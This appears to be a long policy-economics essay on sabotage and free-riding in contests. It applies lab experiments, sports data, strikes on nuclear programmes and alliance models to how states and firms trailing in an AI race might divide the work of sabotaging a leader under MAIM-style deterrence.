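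Each act of sabotage cost 5 units, and the winner received 1,000 units more than the losers. If three equal players start with no sabotage, a single act raises the saboteur's expected payoff by about 30 units before the cost, and raises the third player's by the same amount at no cost to that player. Even a third of the benefit would have more than covered the cost, so players who cared only about their own payoffs would have sabotaged both rivals in every round.

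Equal players sabotaged each rival only 48 per cent of the time. Mutual restraint is a more likely explanation than free-riding, because in most cases a player gained from sabotage whatever the others did, and so had no reason to leave it to somebody else. If all three players hold back, they have the same chances of winning as if all three attack, and they save the cost.

Harbring and colleagues also ran contests in which one or two players were stronger, meaning effort cost them less. They then repeated all the contests with another 90 students, who learned after each round of sabotage which rival had attacked them. The table gives the percentage of sabotage opportunities that players took.

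| Players in the contest | Who attacked whom | Saboteur hidden | Saboteur revealed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three equal | Each other | 48% | 54% |
| One strong, two weak | Weak attacked strong | 74% | 56% |
| | Weak attacked weak | 67% | 42% |
| | Strong attacked weak | 50% | 61% |
| Two strong, one weak | Strong attacked strong | 61% | 42% |
| | Strong attacked weak | 55% | 36% |
| | Weak attacked strong | 50% | 43% |

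When one player was strong and saboteurs stayed hidden, the strong player suffered significantly more sabotage than the weak ones, partly because it sabotaged others less than they did. The weak players attacked the strong player only slightly more often than they attacked each other, and the difference could be due to chance. They had little need to choose between targets because attacks were so cheap.

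Weak players sabotaged a strong player much less when there were two strong players instead of one. Harbring and colleagues suggest that the weak player gave up because it would have had to overtake two stronger rivals. A third competitor far behind two leaders may therefore do little sabotage even if no other trailing competitor could do it instead.

### When the victim knows who did it

Revealing saboteurs' identities reduced sabotage in the unequal contests. When there was one strong player, the weak players' attacks on that player fell from 74 to 56 per cent. Their attacks on each other fell even further, and they now attacked the strong player significantly more often than each other.

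Retaliation probably explains much of this. Players who knew who had attacked them were more likely to sabotage that rival in the next round than a rival who had left them alone. Among three equal players, however, revealing the saboteur didn't reduce sabotage. Identifying saboteurs can discourage a first attack, but it also makes it easier to retaliate after one.

The players could retaliate only by raising another player's costs slightly, which everyone could do. A state that leads in AI could respond with sanctions or military force, so the danger of discovery should deter its rivals more than it deterred these students. The experiment therefore shows the direction of the effect, but not how large it would be among states.

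### Leads, skill and the size of the prize

Leaders might try to avoid attack by holding back until late in the contest. Gürtler, Münster and Nieken tested this in three-person contests with several stages in *Information Policy in Tournaments with Sabotage* (2013). Players who were ahead before the final stage suffered more sabotage and, expecting this, players put in less effort early on. Chowdhury and Gürtler report that early effort recovered when the organiser kept the interim standings secret. This supports the earlier argument that a leader has less reason to hold back if its rivals can't see its progress.

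In a later version of their Threadless study, *Competition and Collaboration in Crowdsourcing Communities*, Riedl, Grad and Lettl (2024) measured designers' skill by the average rating of their previous entries. Their estimates imply that competing made a four-star designer about 5 percentage points more likely to give another four-star designer zero stars. For a one-star designer rating a four-star one, the increase was less than 2 points. Four-star designers were no harsher than usual towards one-star rivals, and one-star designers were more lenient than usual towards each other.

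The strongest competitors were both the main victims and the main saboteurs, as the raffle rule would predict. This suggests that the competitors just behind a leader are the greatest threat to it.

Sabotage did not drive the best designers away. Riedl and colleagues found that highly skilled victims became more likely to enter future contests, while less skilled victims became less likely to. Münster's model raised the opposite concern, that able people would stay out to avoid attack. (Designers could not see who had given them low ratings, and many of them presumably enjoyed the competition for its own sake.)

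Balafoutas and colleagues studied 1,422 judo fights at the 2007 and 2009 world championships, counting penalties for illegally blocking an opponent's attack as sabotage. Amegashie reports that less able fighters did this more often, mostly against more able opponents. Sabotage also increased considerably after a 2009 rule change removed the penalty for a first offence.

A judo bout has only two fighters, so neither can free-ride. Judo data therefore show that people respond to the downsides of committing sabotage, but not whether they would still commit it if a third fighter could do so instead. Researchers also found that Spanish league football teams committed more fouls after the reward for a win rose from two points to three, as Lazear's argument about larger prizes would suggest. But a football match has only two teams, so this finding doesn't test free-riding either.

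Prize size also matters in contests with more than two sides. Riedl and colleagues found that when Threadless raised its prize from $500 to $1,000 in 2005, the effect of competing on zero-star ratings rose by 2.2 percentage points. Even then, competitors remained more lenient than non-competitors on average. Harbring and Irlenbusch (2011), in *Sabotage in Tournaments*, likewise found more sabotage in the laboratory when the gap between prizes was wider. People also sabotaged less when the instructions called it "sabotage".

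Horse racing provides field data on contests with many competitors. Brown and Chowdhury examined 9,646 British races from 2010, in which stewards upheld 847 complaints that a jockey had interfered with another horse. In handicap races, the better horses carry extra weight to even the field. Amegashie reports that interference was substantially more likely in these races. This fits the prediction that damaging a rival is worth more when the result is uncertain, although a jockey can presumably interfere only with nearby horses.

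*Leading-Effect, Risk-Taking and Sabotage in Two-Stage Tournaments* (2017) examined professional sports teams that met in two stages. The data did not support the expectation that the team ahead after the first stage would sabotage its opponent to protect its lead.

Students and athletes also compete under an organiser who sets the prize and can punish rule-breaking, while rival states do not. The choices students and athletes make are good evidence that people notice who threatens them most and respond to costs and prizes. They are much weaker evidence about how many states there would have to be before each left an expensive and dangerous operation to the others.

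### Waiting for somebody else to act

Experiments on the volunteer's dilemma test this waiting more directly. In the mixed equilibrium described earlier, as a group grows, each person volunteers less often and the chance that nobody acts rises. Goeree, Holt and Smith (2017) confirmed in *An experimental examination of the volunteer's dilemma* that individuals volunteer less often in larger groups. But the chance that nobody acted fell with group size, because people in large groups volunteered more often than they would in equilibrium.

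A small excess over the equilibrium rate of volunteering is enough to produce this reversal. Suppose that volunteering costs half of what each person gains. In a group of twelve, each member volunteers 6 per cent of the time in equilibrium, and the chance that nobody acts is 47 per cent. If each volunteered 20 per cent of the time, that chance would fall to 7 per cent.

In these experiments, each person's benefit does not shrink as the group grows. The experiments therefore test whether people wait for each other to act, but not the effect of dilution, which provided most of the leader's protection in the earlier calculation. Even occasional recklessness matters, because a leader with many rivals is safe only if every one of them holds back. In the earlier calculation, eight rivals left the leader alone 76 per cent of the time. If each of them attacked 10 per cent of the time instead of 3,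 the leader would escape only 43 per cent of the time.

Governments may be less reckless than laboratory volunteers, since they deliberate for longer and have far more to lose from a mistake. But they may disagree about how dangerous the leader is, and the most alarmed government may act even if the majority would rather wait.

### Attacks on nuclear programmes

Attacks on nuclear programmes are the nearest precedent for states sabotaging each other's strategic technology. Israel destroyed Iraq's Osirak reactor in June 1981. Iran also benefited, since it was at war with Iraq and had bombed the site the previous year without doing much damage. Israel bore the risk of the operation and most of the diplomatic backlash. The United Nations Security Council, including the United States, unanimously condemned the attack.

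In 2007, Israel's prime minister, Ehud Olmert, asked President George W. Bush to destroy a reactor that Syria was building in secret. Bush declined, and Israel destroyed it alone. The United States was far stronger and also opposed the reactor, but Israel had more to lose from a nuclear-armed neighbour. As in the military alliances discussed earlier, the burden fell on the state with the most at stake rather than the largest one.

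Israel again moved first in June 2025, when it attacked Iran's nuclear facilities. This time the United States joined nine days later. Iran fired missiles at Israel and then at an American base in Qatar, which had taken no part in the attacks. Bystanders can therefore suffer retaliation too, at least if they host an attacker's forces.

These are only a few cases, chosen because the attacks took place. In *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, Fuhrmann and Kreps (2010) statistically analyzed both attacks that states carried out and attacks they seriously considered. States were more likely to consider or carry out an attack when they had already fought the target, when the two states' foreign policies diverged, and when the target was highly autocratic. This suggests that states act when they have specific reasons to fear a particular rival.

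The United States considered attacking China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s, and the Soviet Union considered it in 1969, but neither attacked. These abandoned plans are public, but historians can't count plans that remain secret or sabotage that the victim mistook for an accident.

These gaps distort the historical record in opposite directions. Unrecorded covert operations make sabotage look rarer than it was, while unrecorded inaction makes states look more willing to act alone than they were. A government that quietly leaves the work to another may never draw up a plan for anyone to find. Free-riding is therefore especially hard to detect, and a list of attacks cannot show how common it was.

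Most of the attacks were also by a leading state against a trailing one, the reverse of what MAIM relies on. Israel almost certainly had nuclear weapons before 1981, while Iraq, Syria and Iran did not. The Allied sabotage of heavy-water production in Norway during the Second World War is a closer match, since the Allies feared that Germany was ahead of them in building a bomb. But they were already at war with Germany, so they had little further retaliation to fear.

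The attackers in the nuclear cases wanted to prevent a danger that other states also feared, and did not expect to win a prize they would have to share. The nuclear record is therefore more informative about AI rivals that fear what a leader would do with its lead than about rivals that mainly want the lead for themselves.

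## How trailing competitors can act together, and how a leader can divide them

Israel acted alone because it feared a nuclear-armed neighbour, but trailing competitors that only want the prize may each gain too little to act alone. In the earlier example, the leader has a strength of 60, four rivals have 10 each, and an operation that costs 1 is worth 0.64 to each rival. If the four split the cost equally, each gains 0.39 net.

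Each would still do better if the other three paid. Those three would have reason to go ahead, since each would pay a third of the cost and still gain 0.30, while the fourth would keep its full 0.64. If another rival dropped out, the remaining two would pay 0.50 each and gain 0.14. Neither of those two can profitably leave, because the other would not act alone. An unenforced agreement among four rivals is therefore likely to shrink to two that pay and two that free-ride. If more than two insist on free-riding, the operation does not happen.

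### Ways to share the cost

A binding contract would solve the free-rider problem, but members would need a way to check that everyone had contributed and someone who could compel those who had not. This is feasible for an open measure such as a joint export ban. It is much harder for covert sabotage, because no court will enforce the contract, and a member that proves its contribution may reveal its methods to the others and perhaps to the leader.

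Rivals can act together without a court if each contribution depends on the others. Suppose each rival pays 0.25 into a fund that returns the money unless all four pay. Paying is never worse than refusing, because a rival gets its money back if any of the others refuses. In the earlier case without refunds, a rival had to be about 73 per cent confident that each of the others would pay. With refunds, rivals need only trust whoever holds the money and be able to see whether the fund is full.

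If the fourth rival expects the other three to start a new fund without it, it has good reason to refuse. The fund works only if the three can commit to abandoning the operation after a refusal, even though continuing without the fourth would still earn each of them 0.30.

Members don't need to enforce their agreement if the operation would fail without every one of them, as an embargo would if any one of four suppliers could break it. Each still needs to see that the others are ready before it commits. But an indispensable member can also hold out for better terms. The other three suppliers would gain even if they paid its share, so it can demand to take part for free. If two members make that demand, the negotiations may collapse.

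Repeated dealings allow members to punish a free-rider later. Suppose that the leader recovers after each operation, so the rivals face the same choice every year. A member that secretly skips its payment saves 0.25 a year while the others cover the shortfall. If they discover this after $k$ years and cooperation then ends for good, the cheat loses 0.39 in every later year. Let $\delta$ be the value of a gain next year relative to the same gain now, including the chance that the contest is over by then. Cheating does not pay if

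$$\delta^k \ge \frac{0.25}{0.25 + 0.39} \approx 0.39$$

$\delta$ must be at least 0.39 if the others notice within a year, and at least 0.83 if they take five years. Cooperation therefore requires either quick detection or a contest that everyone expects to last. Detection is harder if a member can claim to be sabotaging some other competitor, which it might actually be doing in one of Münster's many equilibria.

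The punishment also has to be believable. If cooperation ends, the three honest members lose their gains too, so they would rather carry on without the cheat, which could then free-ride forever. They need a penalty that hurts them less, such as shutting the cheat out of trade or research. Several members might also leave together, perhaps to make their own deal with the leader. *Coalitions in Repeated Games* (Ali and Liu, 2026) models promises and punishments that deter whole coalitions from breaking away, both when members can pay each other and when they cannot.

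A group with one strong member needs much less of this. When the rivals have strengths of 30 and 10, the stronger one will pay the whole cost of 1 by itself. If the operation cost 2.2, more than the stronger rival's gain of 1.91, the weaker one could cover the difference of 0.29, which is less than half of its gain of 0.64. The stronger rival only has to insist on receiving the money first. The weaker one then cannot free-ride, because it knows that nothing will happen unless it pays.

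### Partners that will compete again

Even partners that can observe each other's contributions have a reason for distrust, because they will compete for the prize once the leader falls. Each would like the others to contribute most of the resources now, both to save its own and to leave them weaker later.

In *Olson vs. Coase*, Esteban and Sákovics (2002) worked out how this affects an alliance. Their model has three contestants who differ in power, the influence each gets from a unit of effort. The cost of effort rises with the square of effort. Two contestants can postpone their own conflict and fight the third together. If they win, they fight each other for the prize. Each partner chooses its own effort in both fights.

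After defeating the leader, the partners fight each other for the prize. If the prize is worth 100 and they are equally powerful, each has an even chance of winning this second fight and spends 12.5 on it. Defeating the leader is therefore worth 37.5 to each partner instead of 50, so both have less reason to spend on the first fight, in which each also hopes to rely on the other.

The table applies the model to a leader with a power of 60 and two trailing competitors with 20 each. The last two rows add commitments that Esteban and Sákovics rule out.

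| Arrangement | Leader's chance of winning | Payoff to leader | Payoff to each trailing competitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| No alliance | 65% | 54.0 | 10.2 |
| Alliance, then a fight between the partners | 78% | 68.9 | 6.8 |
| Alliance with a guaranteed equal split | 75% | 65.6 | 10.2 |
| Guaranteed split and jointly chosen efforts | 68% | 57.1 | 10.6 |

An alliance without commitments reduces each partner's payoff by a third and benefits the leader. A guaranteed split only restores the payoffs the partners had before allying. If they can also bind each other to the efforts that maximise their combined payoff, they gain, but only slightly.

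In their numerical results, Esteban and Sákovics found no distribution of power under which two of the three contestants would both want an alliance. The contestant facing the alliance always gained. When all three were equally powerful, two would ally only if their aims were identical, not just partly shared. A common dislike of the leader may therefore not be enough for an alliance if the partners still care a lot about which of them replaces it.

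The partners in this model must defeat the leader outright before either can win anything, so they face harsher conditions than joint saboteurs would. In a raffle, sabotage that only weakens the leader immediately improves both partners' chances. The model therefore supports the claim that future rivalry discourages partners from contributing more strongly than the claim that joint sabotage is never worthwhile.

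The result also depends on partners being free to hold back effort. Esteban and Sákovics cite earlier models with fixed efforts in which two of three contestants always form an alliance if together they are stronger than the sum of their separate strengths. *The alliance formation puzzle and capacity constraints* (Konrad and Kovenock, 2009) showed that alliances can also form when contestants' budget limits are neither very tight nor very loose. *Power Consolidation* (Polborn and Polborn, 2025) modelled three members of an authoritarian regime who share the spoils of office according to their power. Two of them may join forces to remove the third, even though both foresee that they will then turn on each other.

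### What partners do in experiments

Partners in laboratory experiments cooperate more than these models predict. In *Brothers in arms*, Ke, Konrad and Morath (2013) had two students compete as allies against a third for a prize of 450 tokens. Some pairs would split the prize equally if they won, and others would have to fight over it. In theory, the first kind of pair should spend a total of 50 tokens and the second kind only 18. Both kinds spent far more. An early version of the paper reported no difference between the two kinds, but the published version reported that pairs who expected a fight spent less.

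In a questionnaire, about a third of the students who would share the prize said they had tried to benefit from their partner's effort, compared with nearly half of those who would have to fight for it. Former allies fought each other about as hard as strangers did, so a shared victory created little goodwill.

In *Alliances in the Shadow of Conflict*, Ke, Konrad and Morath (2013) let victorious partners choose between splitting the prize and fighting over it. A fight was expensive enough that each partner could expect to keep only a quarter of the prize's value, so even one offered 30 per cent should have accepted. But partners offered the smaller share often chose to fight, and pairs that faced an unequal split put less effort into defeating their common opponent.

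Some pairs first had to declare whether they intended to share peacefully. Most of those whose declarations were public promised to do so, but this did not make fights less likely. Fights were more likely, and fiercer, when one partner had contributed much more than the other to the joint effort. So in a group where one strong member contributes nearly everything, free-riding that is harmless during the sabotage may provoke a conflict afterwards.

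Choosing partners is a further problem. In *Endogenous group formation in experimental contests* (2015), players with little motivation to compete had reason to join an alliance and leave the effort to a more motivated partner, so highly motivated players preferred to stand alone. A runner-up might likewise turn down weaker allies that would contribute little but expect a share of the gains.

### Coalitions that do not attack the leader

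Coalitions among competitors may reduce sabotage. Brown and Chiang (2008) added coalitions to Lazear's model of promotion contests and assumed that a coalition's chance of winning depends on its size. According to Chowdhury and Gürtler's summary, if size has a strong enough effect, some of the contestants form a coalition and total sabotage falls. If the effect is weak enough, all the contestants join a single coalition and nobody sabotages anyone. That coalition includes the leader, so trailing competitors that can cooperate may prefer settling with the leader to attacking it together. Chowdhury and Gürtler doubt that such coalitions are feasible in sport or at work, and they note that economists have rarely studied sabotage by groups.

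A coalition may also contain a member that does not want it to succeed. Baik and Lee model this kind of internal opposition with residents who can help or sabotage their own region's bid for an airport. No resident does both. Only one resident in each region is active, either the one who would gain most from the airport or the one who would suffer most, depending on how strongly residents feel and how effective sabotage is. Because residents sabotage only their own region's bid, the model cannot show whether a group would attack a leader.

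Like that unhappy resident, a weak trailing competitor that fears the runner-up more than the leader might join a coalition against the leader in order to obstruct the coalition. The other members would then have to watch for disloyalty as well as missed payments.

### Balancing, buck-passing and bandwagoning

Scholars of international relations have terms for these choices. States balance when they join forces against the strongest state, pass the buck when they free-ride by leaving that work to others, and bandwagon when they side with the strongest state.

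In *Chain Gangs and Passed Bucks* (1990), Thomas Christensen and Jack Snyder asked why European states before 1914 tied themselves so closely to their allies that one reckless ally could drag the others into war, yet passed the buck in the 1930s. They argued that leaders' beliefs about attack and defence explained the difference. Before 1914, leaders thought the attacker had the advantage, so a state could not risk waiting while an ally fell. In the 1930s, they thought the defender had the advantage, so each state expected others to hold out without its help.

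If this is right, trailing competitors should cooperate when they think the leader is about to get out of reach, and wait for each other to act when they think there is plenty of time. When time is short, each contribution seems necessary because waiting is dangerous, as in an operation that fails without every member.

Keir Lieber challenged the history behind this argument in *The New History of World War I and What It Means for International Relations Theory* (2007), arguing that German leaders in 1914 did not expect an easy victory and knew that the war might be long. John Mearsheimer's *The Tragedy of Great Power Politics* (2001) instead explains buck-passing by geography and the distribution of power. A state that borders the threatening power has more reason to balance, while one behind a sea or another country can more safely leave balancing to others. This explanation fits the earlier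 cases better, since Israel and the Baltic states acted or paid because the danger was close.

Randall Schweller argued in *Bandwagoning for Profit* (1994) that states often bandwagon, or join the stronger side, because they hope to share in its gains. Chan and Man (2007), in *Help and Factionalism in Politics and Organizations*, describe the same motive in contests for office or promotion. In their model, each player has one unit of effort and can use it to compete or to help someone else. A candidate's chance of winning is proportional to its ability multiplied by the number of people working for it, including itself. The winner keeps the first prize and divides a second prize among its helpers. If the winner has no helpers, the other players share the second prize equally.

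Suppose A has an ability of 60, B and C have 20 each, and the first prize is worth 100. If all three compete, C wins 20 per cent of the time. If C helps A instead, A wins 86 per cent of the time. C is better off helping A if the second prize is worth more than about 38, and would rather help A than B whatever the second prize is worth. Chan and Man found that more able candidates attract at least as many helpers as less able ones. In Münster's model, the winner has nothing to share, so the more able candidates attract the most sabotage.

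### What it costs to buy off a rival

A leader can also pay rivals not to attack. With rivals of strength 30 and 10, only the stronger one would carry out the operation. It would gain a net 0.91, and the leader would lose 2.55. If the leader pays the stronger rival 0.95 not to act, that rival is slightly better off than if it had attacked, and the leader saves 1.60. The weaker rival receives nothing and loses the 0.64 it would have gained from the other's attack.

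The leader and a potential saboteur have room for a deal because sabotage uses up 1 and gives 0.64 to a bystander. As long as only the prize is at stake, the leader can also pay a perfectly united coalition not to attack. Sabotage would take 2.55 from the leader and give the same amount to the rivals jointly, but they would have to spend 1 on the operation, leaving them a net gain of only 1.55.

Buying off four equal rivals is cheaper still, although they would gain 1.55 by acting together. Since a single rival will not act alone, the leader needs to buy off only three, by offering each slightly more than 0.14. Any rival will accept this offer. If two others have already accepted, refusing and sharing the cost of the operation with the one that remains would earn it only 0.14. If fewer than two others have accepted, the operation will go ahead without it, so it can take the money and free-ride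 as well. The leader spends about 0.42 in total, less than half of what it would have to pay one strong rival.

If the operation needs all four rivals, the leader has to win over only one, by offering it slightly more than 0.39. The need for all four prevented free-riding, but it also gives the leader four chances to stop the operation.

The calculation changes when the leader's victory would endanger all its rivals. Suppose again that each of the four rivals would lose 100 if the leader won. Each would then gain 2.19 by acting alone, so the leader would have to pay all four, and the total of almost 8.8 would far exceed the 2.55 it would save. The leader would do better to reduce the danger, for instance by accepting inspections or limits that make its victory less threatening.

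### Sharing access

A leader might offer technology instead of money. In the example with rivals of strength 30 and 10, access that raised the stronger rival's strength from 30 to 31.3 would be worth as much to that rival as the operation. The leader's chance of winning would fall by only 0.8 percentage points, which is less than the 0.91 it would have to pay in cash. The rest of the stronger rival's gain would come from the weaker rival, whose chance would also fall slightly.

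But the stronger rival could accept the access and then sabotage the leader anyway, for a further net gain of 0.95. Sharing technology deters sabotage only if the leader can withdraw it, as it can when the rival uses a system that the leader still runs. The leader also has to know who attacked it, because otherwise a rival can keep the access and let suspicion fall on somebody else.

### Singling out one rival for retaliation

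A leader can spend less dividing a coalition with threats than with payments, if it never has to carry the threats out. Suppose the operation needs all four equal rivals and the leader can retaliate against only one. If it picks its victim at random, each rival faces a one-in-four chance of being hit, so the damage has to exceed 1.55 to outweigh a net gain of 0.39. If the leader names the victim in advance, damage of slightly more than 0.39 is enough to make that rival drop out, and the operation fails because it needs all four.

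The other three can answer by promising to compensate the named rival. The retaliation must then again do more than 1.55 of damage to deter them, because the four share the loss. But like promises to share the original cost, this promise is hard to believe because the others already have their gains once the operation is over. They may also be content to see a future competitor weakened.

Carrying out the threat also exposes the leader to further attacks. Chowdhury and Gürtler describe experiments by Bolle, Tan and Zizzo (2014) showing that when victims of retaliation can strike back, attacks may escalate until everyone reaches the worst possible outcome. A rival that expects the leader to fear such escalation may ignore the threat.

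### Why the leader's promises may fail

Rivals will accept a share of the winnings instead of sabotaging the leader only if they expect to receive it. The leader wants to prevent sabotage during the contest, but once it has won, it may no longer need its rivals' restraint and can keep everything. Chan and Man avoid this problem by assuming that the winner cannot keep the second prize. A newly elected politician has to appoint somebody to each office, but a state that has won a decisive technological lead may not have to share anything.

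Payment in advance shifts the risk to the leader, since a rival can take the money and attack later. Instalments limit what either side can lose at any one time. They work while the rival can still do damage and the leader can still stop paying. If the leader is about to get out of reach, the rival can foresee that the payments will end, and it will be most tempted to attack at the last moment when sabotage would still work.

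Payments may also attract new threats, because a competitor that sees the leader pay for restraint has reason to acquire the means of sabotage, even if it never intended to use them. In the example with strengths of 30 and 10, if the weaker rival could cut the cost of the operation from 1 to 0.5, it could credibly threaten to act alone, and the leader would have to pay it too.

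## What this implies for states and firms trailing in AI

How far these results apply to AI depends on who is competing. A weaker leader improves a state's odds of winning the prize only if that state already had some chance of winning it.

### Who can still win

In late 2026, the AI race among states looks like a contest between the United States and China. *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Winter-Levy et al., 2026) reports that American companies produce the most powerful models, and that the two countries hold a large share of the world's top AI researchers, computing power and investment. Five American companies control about 70 per cent of the computing power used for AI, according to Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026). Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) concludes that no middle power, such as Britain, France or Japan,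 can match either country on its own.

Middle powers also depend on the leader for access to advanced models. In June 2026, the US government ordered the AI company Anthropic to cut off all foreign users of Mythos, its most advanced model, less than two weeks after the company announced that it was extending access to governments and institutions in fifteen partner countries. The government later lifted the order.

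The number of contestants could grow. Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment, estimates in *Anton Leicht on how middle powers avoid losing everything* that a group of allied democracies could become a third contestant by spending about $500 billion over four years on their own frontier models. Bego (2026) argues in *How a surge in defence and dual-use technology investment* that military spending could start to spread the AI market across more countries.

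A third contestant would bring free-riding back. Suppose the leader has a strength of 60, the runner-up has 40, and an operation would take 6 units from the leader. With a prize of 100, the operation is worth 2.55 to the runner-up. If an alliance of democracies enters with a strength of 20, the operation's value falls to 1.75 for the runner-up and is 0.88 for the alliance. If the operation costs 2, neither would gain enough to carry it out alone, although it is worth 2.63 to the two together.

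### What a state without a frontier programme has to gain

If only the United States and China can win, neither can count on a third contestant to weaken the other. China may still refrain from sabotage because it expects retaliation, but it would have no other contestant to free-ride on.

A state with no frontier programme cannot win however much the leader slips, so it would sabotage the leader only out of fear of the leader or for side benefits such as protecting a domestic industry. But weakening the leader makes the runner-up more likely to win, and the state may fear the runner-up too. The table shows what the same operation is worth to such a state, depending on how much it would lose under each winner.

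| Loss if the leader wins | Loss if the runner-up wins | Value of the operation |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | +2.55 |
| 100 | 50 | +1.28 |
| 100 | 100 | 0 |
| 50 | 100 | −1.28 |

If the operation costs 1, a state that would lose 100 under the leader is willing to act alone only if it would lose less than about 61 under the runner-up. A European government that dislikes American dominance but dreads Chinese dominance belongs in the last row. It would rather protect the leader than attack it.

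A state that fears both contestants equally gains nothing from weakening one of them. Weakening both by a tenth doesn't help either as long as somebody still wins, because the odds stay at 60 to 40. This is why the most ambitious middle-power proposals aim to stop every contestant.

Even a state that fears only the leader has a reason to wait, because the runner-up wants to win and may be willing to sabotage the leader for that reason alone. Middle powers could then benefit without facing retaliation, much as the weaker of two unequal rivals did in the earlier examples.

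### Trailing firms

Free-riding should be more common among firms than among states, because there are more firms. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google in the United States and DeepSeek in China all build advanced models. A firm that damaged the front-runner would help all the others, and most firms would gain more by spending the same money on their own models.

The law also bars firms from most kinds of sabotage. Lobbying a government for tougher rules on the leader is legal, but it may backfire because the firm that lobbies may have to follow those rules too. In June 2026, the US government restricted Anthropic's models and also kept OpenAI from releasing its newest model to the public, before lifting both restrictions.

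Having several strong firms also protects the leading state. Suppose the strongest firm always wins, three American firms have strengths of 60, 55 and 50, and the best Chinese firm has 40. Sabotaging only the strongest American firm would give the lead to the second American firm. To put the Chinese firm in front, a saboteur would have to remove a total of more than 45 units of strength from the three American firms. If the United States had only the firm with a strength of 60, removing just over 20 would be enough.

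### What MAIM assumes about the saboteur

Under MAIM, rivals deter a bid for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage it. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang presented this partly as a description of the current situation. They argue that a state seeking AI dominance threatens its rivals because it could dominate them if it succeeds and endanger everyone if it loses control of its AI. Rivals can follow its progress through espionage and disrupt it relatively easily, by means ranging from covert cyberattacks to strikes on data centres.

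The proposal does not specify which rival should act. This omission is harmless when there are two superpowers, because only one rival could carry out the threat.

Under MAIM's premises, free-riding among several rivals is a fairly small problem, because their motive for sabotage is a shared danger and the cost is supposed to be low. In the earlier calculation with those two conditions, the chance that nobody acted stayed below 10 per cent however many rivals there were.

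The threat of sabotage can deter a leader that does not know which rival would act. If the leader thinks that each of four rivals has a 30 per cent chance of acting, and that they decide independently, it faces a 76 per cent chance that at least one will. A larger group can therefore deter the leader more even when each member is less likely to act. The threat weakens if the rivals hesitate for the same reason, such as fear of the same retaliation, because they may then all hold back.

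MAIM is therefore most vulnerable to free-riding where its premises are weakest, because the earlier results about dilution apply again if sabotage turns out to be expensive or if rivals mostly want the prize.

### How long a rival can afford to wait

Critics have questioned whether rivals would see a breakthrough coming and whether they could respond without starting a war. The answers affect how long it makes sense for a trailing state or firm to leave the sabotage to others.

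Suppose a rival gains $b$ from the operation, which costs $c$. It can act now, or wait a month and act then if nobody else has. Let $w$ be the chance that another rival acts during the month, and $h$ the chance that the leader gets out of reach if nobody does. Waiting is better when

$$h < \frac{w}{1-w} \times \frac{c}{b-c}$$

In the earlier example of four equal rivals that want the prize and also fear the leader, the operation was worth 3.19 to each rival and cost 1 to carry out. A rival that sees a 20 per cent chance of another rival acting should wait only if the risk of missing its opportunity is below 11 per cent. If the cost rises to 2, it should wait as long as that risk is below 42 per cent.

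Observability matters because a rival has to estimate $h$. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, examines whether China would notice an American breakthrough in time. Even very fast progress would probably take long enough for a rival to detect its early stages, especially as AI systems took over more of the research. But espionage shows what a project is doing now, and a government could still misjudge where it would lead. Progress might be so fast that China is caught unprepared, or so slow that the United States never gains a decisive advantage.

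A rival that can track the leader's progress accurately can wait until the last safe moment to sabotage it, which gives others more time to act first. A rival with poor information must risk either acting too early or missing its chance. States with weak intelligence services may not notice the danger at all, which leaves the decision to the few that do.

*Modeling the geopolitics of AI development*, a scenario study, argues that trailing states are likely to attack once it becomes obvious that time is against them, which happens when AI research is highly predictable or highly visible to opponents. The study does not specify which of the "laggard(s)" would strike first. Its scenario leads to war between superpowers, so each trailing state would have good reason to let another start it.

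*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* gives a reason not to delay sabotage too long. In the nuclear stand-off it uses for comparison, a first strike with an even chance of success is worthwhile only if the prize outweighs all the damage retaliation would do. Both sides can wait because retaliation remains possible after a strike. In its model of an AI race, a state that wins with a controllable system dominates the other completely and the loser cannot retaliate, so sabotage has to come before the leader wins.

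The risk of escalation, by contrast, strengthens the incentive to free-ride. *Against racing to AGI* points out that better monitoring and security may make covert sabotage increasingly infeasible. MAIM would then rest entirely on threats of missile attack, which the paper considers dangerously unstable. This would raise $c$ sharply, and middle powers without long-range weapons would be unable to act. Each state that had such weapons would have more reason to hope that another would use them.

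According to the same paper, deterrence probably could not halt AI for good, though it might slow the most advanced systems for a while. If so, a saboteur would have to act repeatedly, and bystanders would benefit each time.

### Models with only two players

Formal models of an AI race rarely capture any of this, because they usually have two players. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, May 2026) models whether states would agree to stop developing superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all economically relevant work. In the model, two states each choose to race or to pause. If a state races and wins, there is a 15 per cent risk of a catastrophe that harms both.

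The formulas make a mutual pause stable once a catastrophe is at least 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good, assuming the two states are equally capable, the winner takes everything, and there is little uncertainty about the technology. But until a catastrophe is about 8.9 times as bad, each state would still race if it expected the other to, so between those values the outcome depends on whether each trusts the other to pause.

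Roussel and colleagues model two powers, though they acknowledge that the world has more. They justify the simplification by the "immense concentration" of the computing infrastructure and talent that superintelligence requires. They expect more players to make a pause harder to sustain, citing an earlier model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman. Neither player in their model can sabotage the other, so adding a third would not by itself show who would attack the leader.

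*Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) also considers two states. The leader tries to show that it would not use a decisive advantage against the other state's sovereignty, hoping to prevent an attack before it gains that advantage. This would be harder with several frightened rivals, because the leader would have to convince every one that might be willing to act alone.

Policy proposals often have the same two-sided focus. Perry World House's collection of papers, *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), focuses particularly on the United States and China. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues likewise treat both countries' participation as key to the draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025).

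A two-player model is reasonable for predicting what the runner-up would do to win the prize, but it is less useful for predicting how the many states that fear the outcome would divide the work of preventing it.

### An agreement among middle powers

*Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* argues that middle powers have little hope of competing or of stopping a superpower alone. One alternative, which the paper calls the "Vassal's Wager", is to ally with one superpower and hope that it wins. This form of bandwagoning succeeds only if the patron wins the race, keeps control of its AI, avoids a devastating war and then respects its ally's sovereignty. If the patron has a 60 per cent chance of winning and a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe when it does, the wager fails almost half the time, even without counting the risks of war or betrayal.

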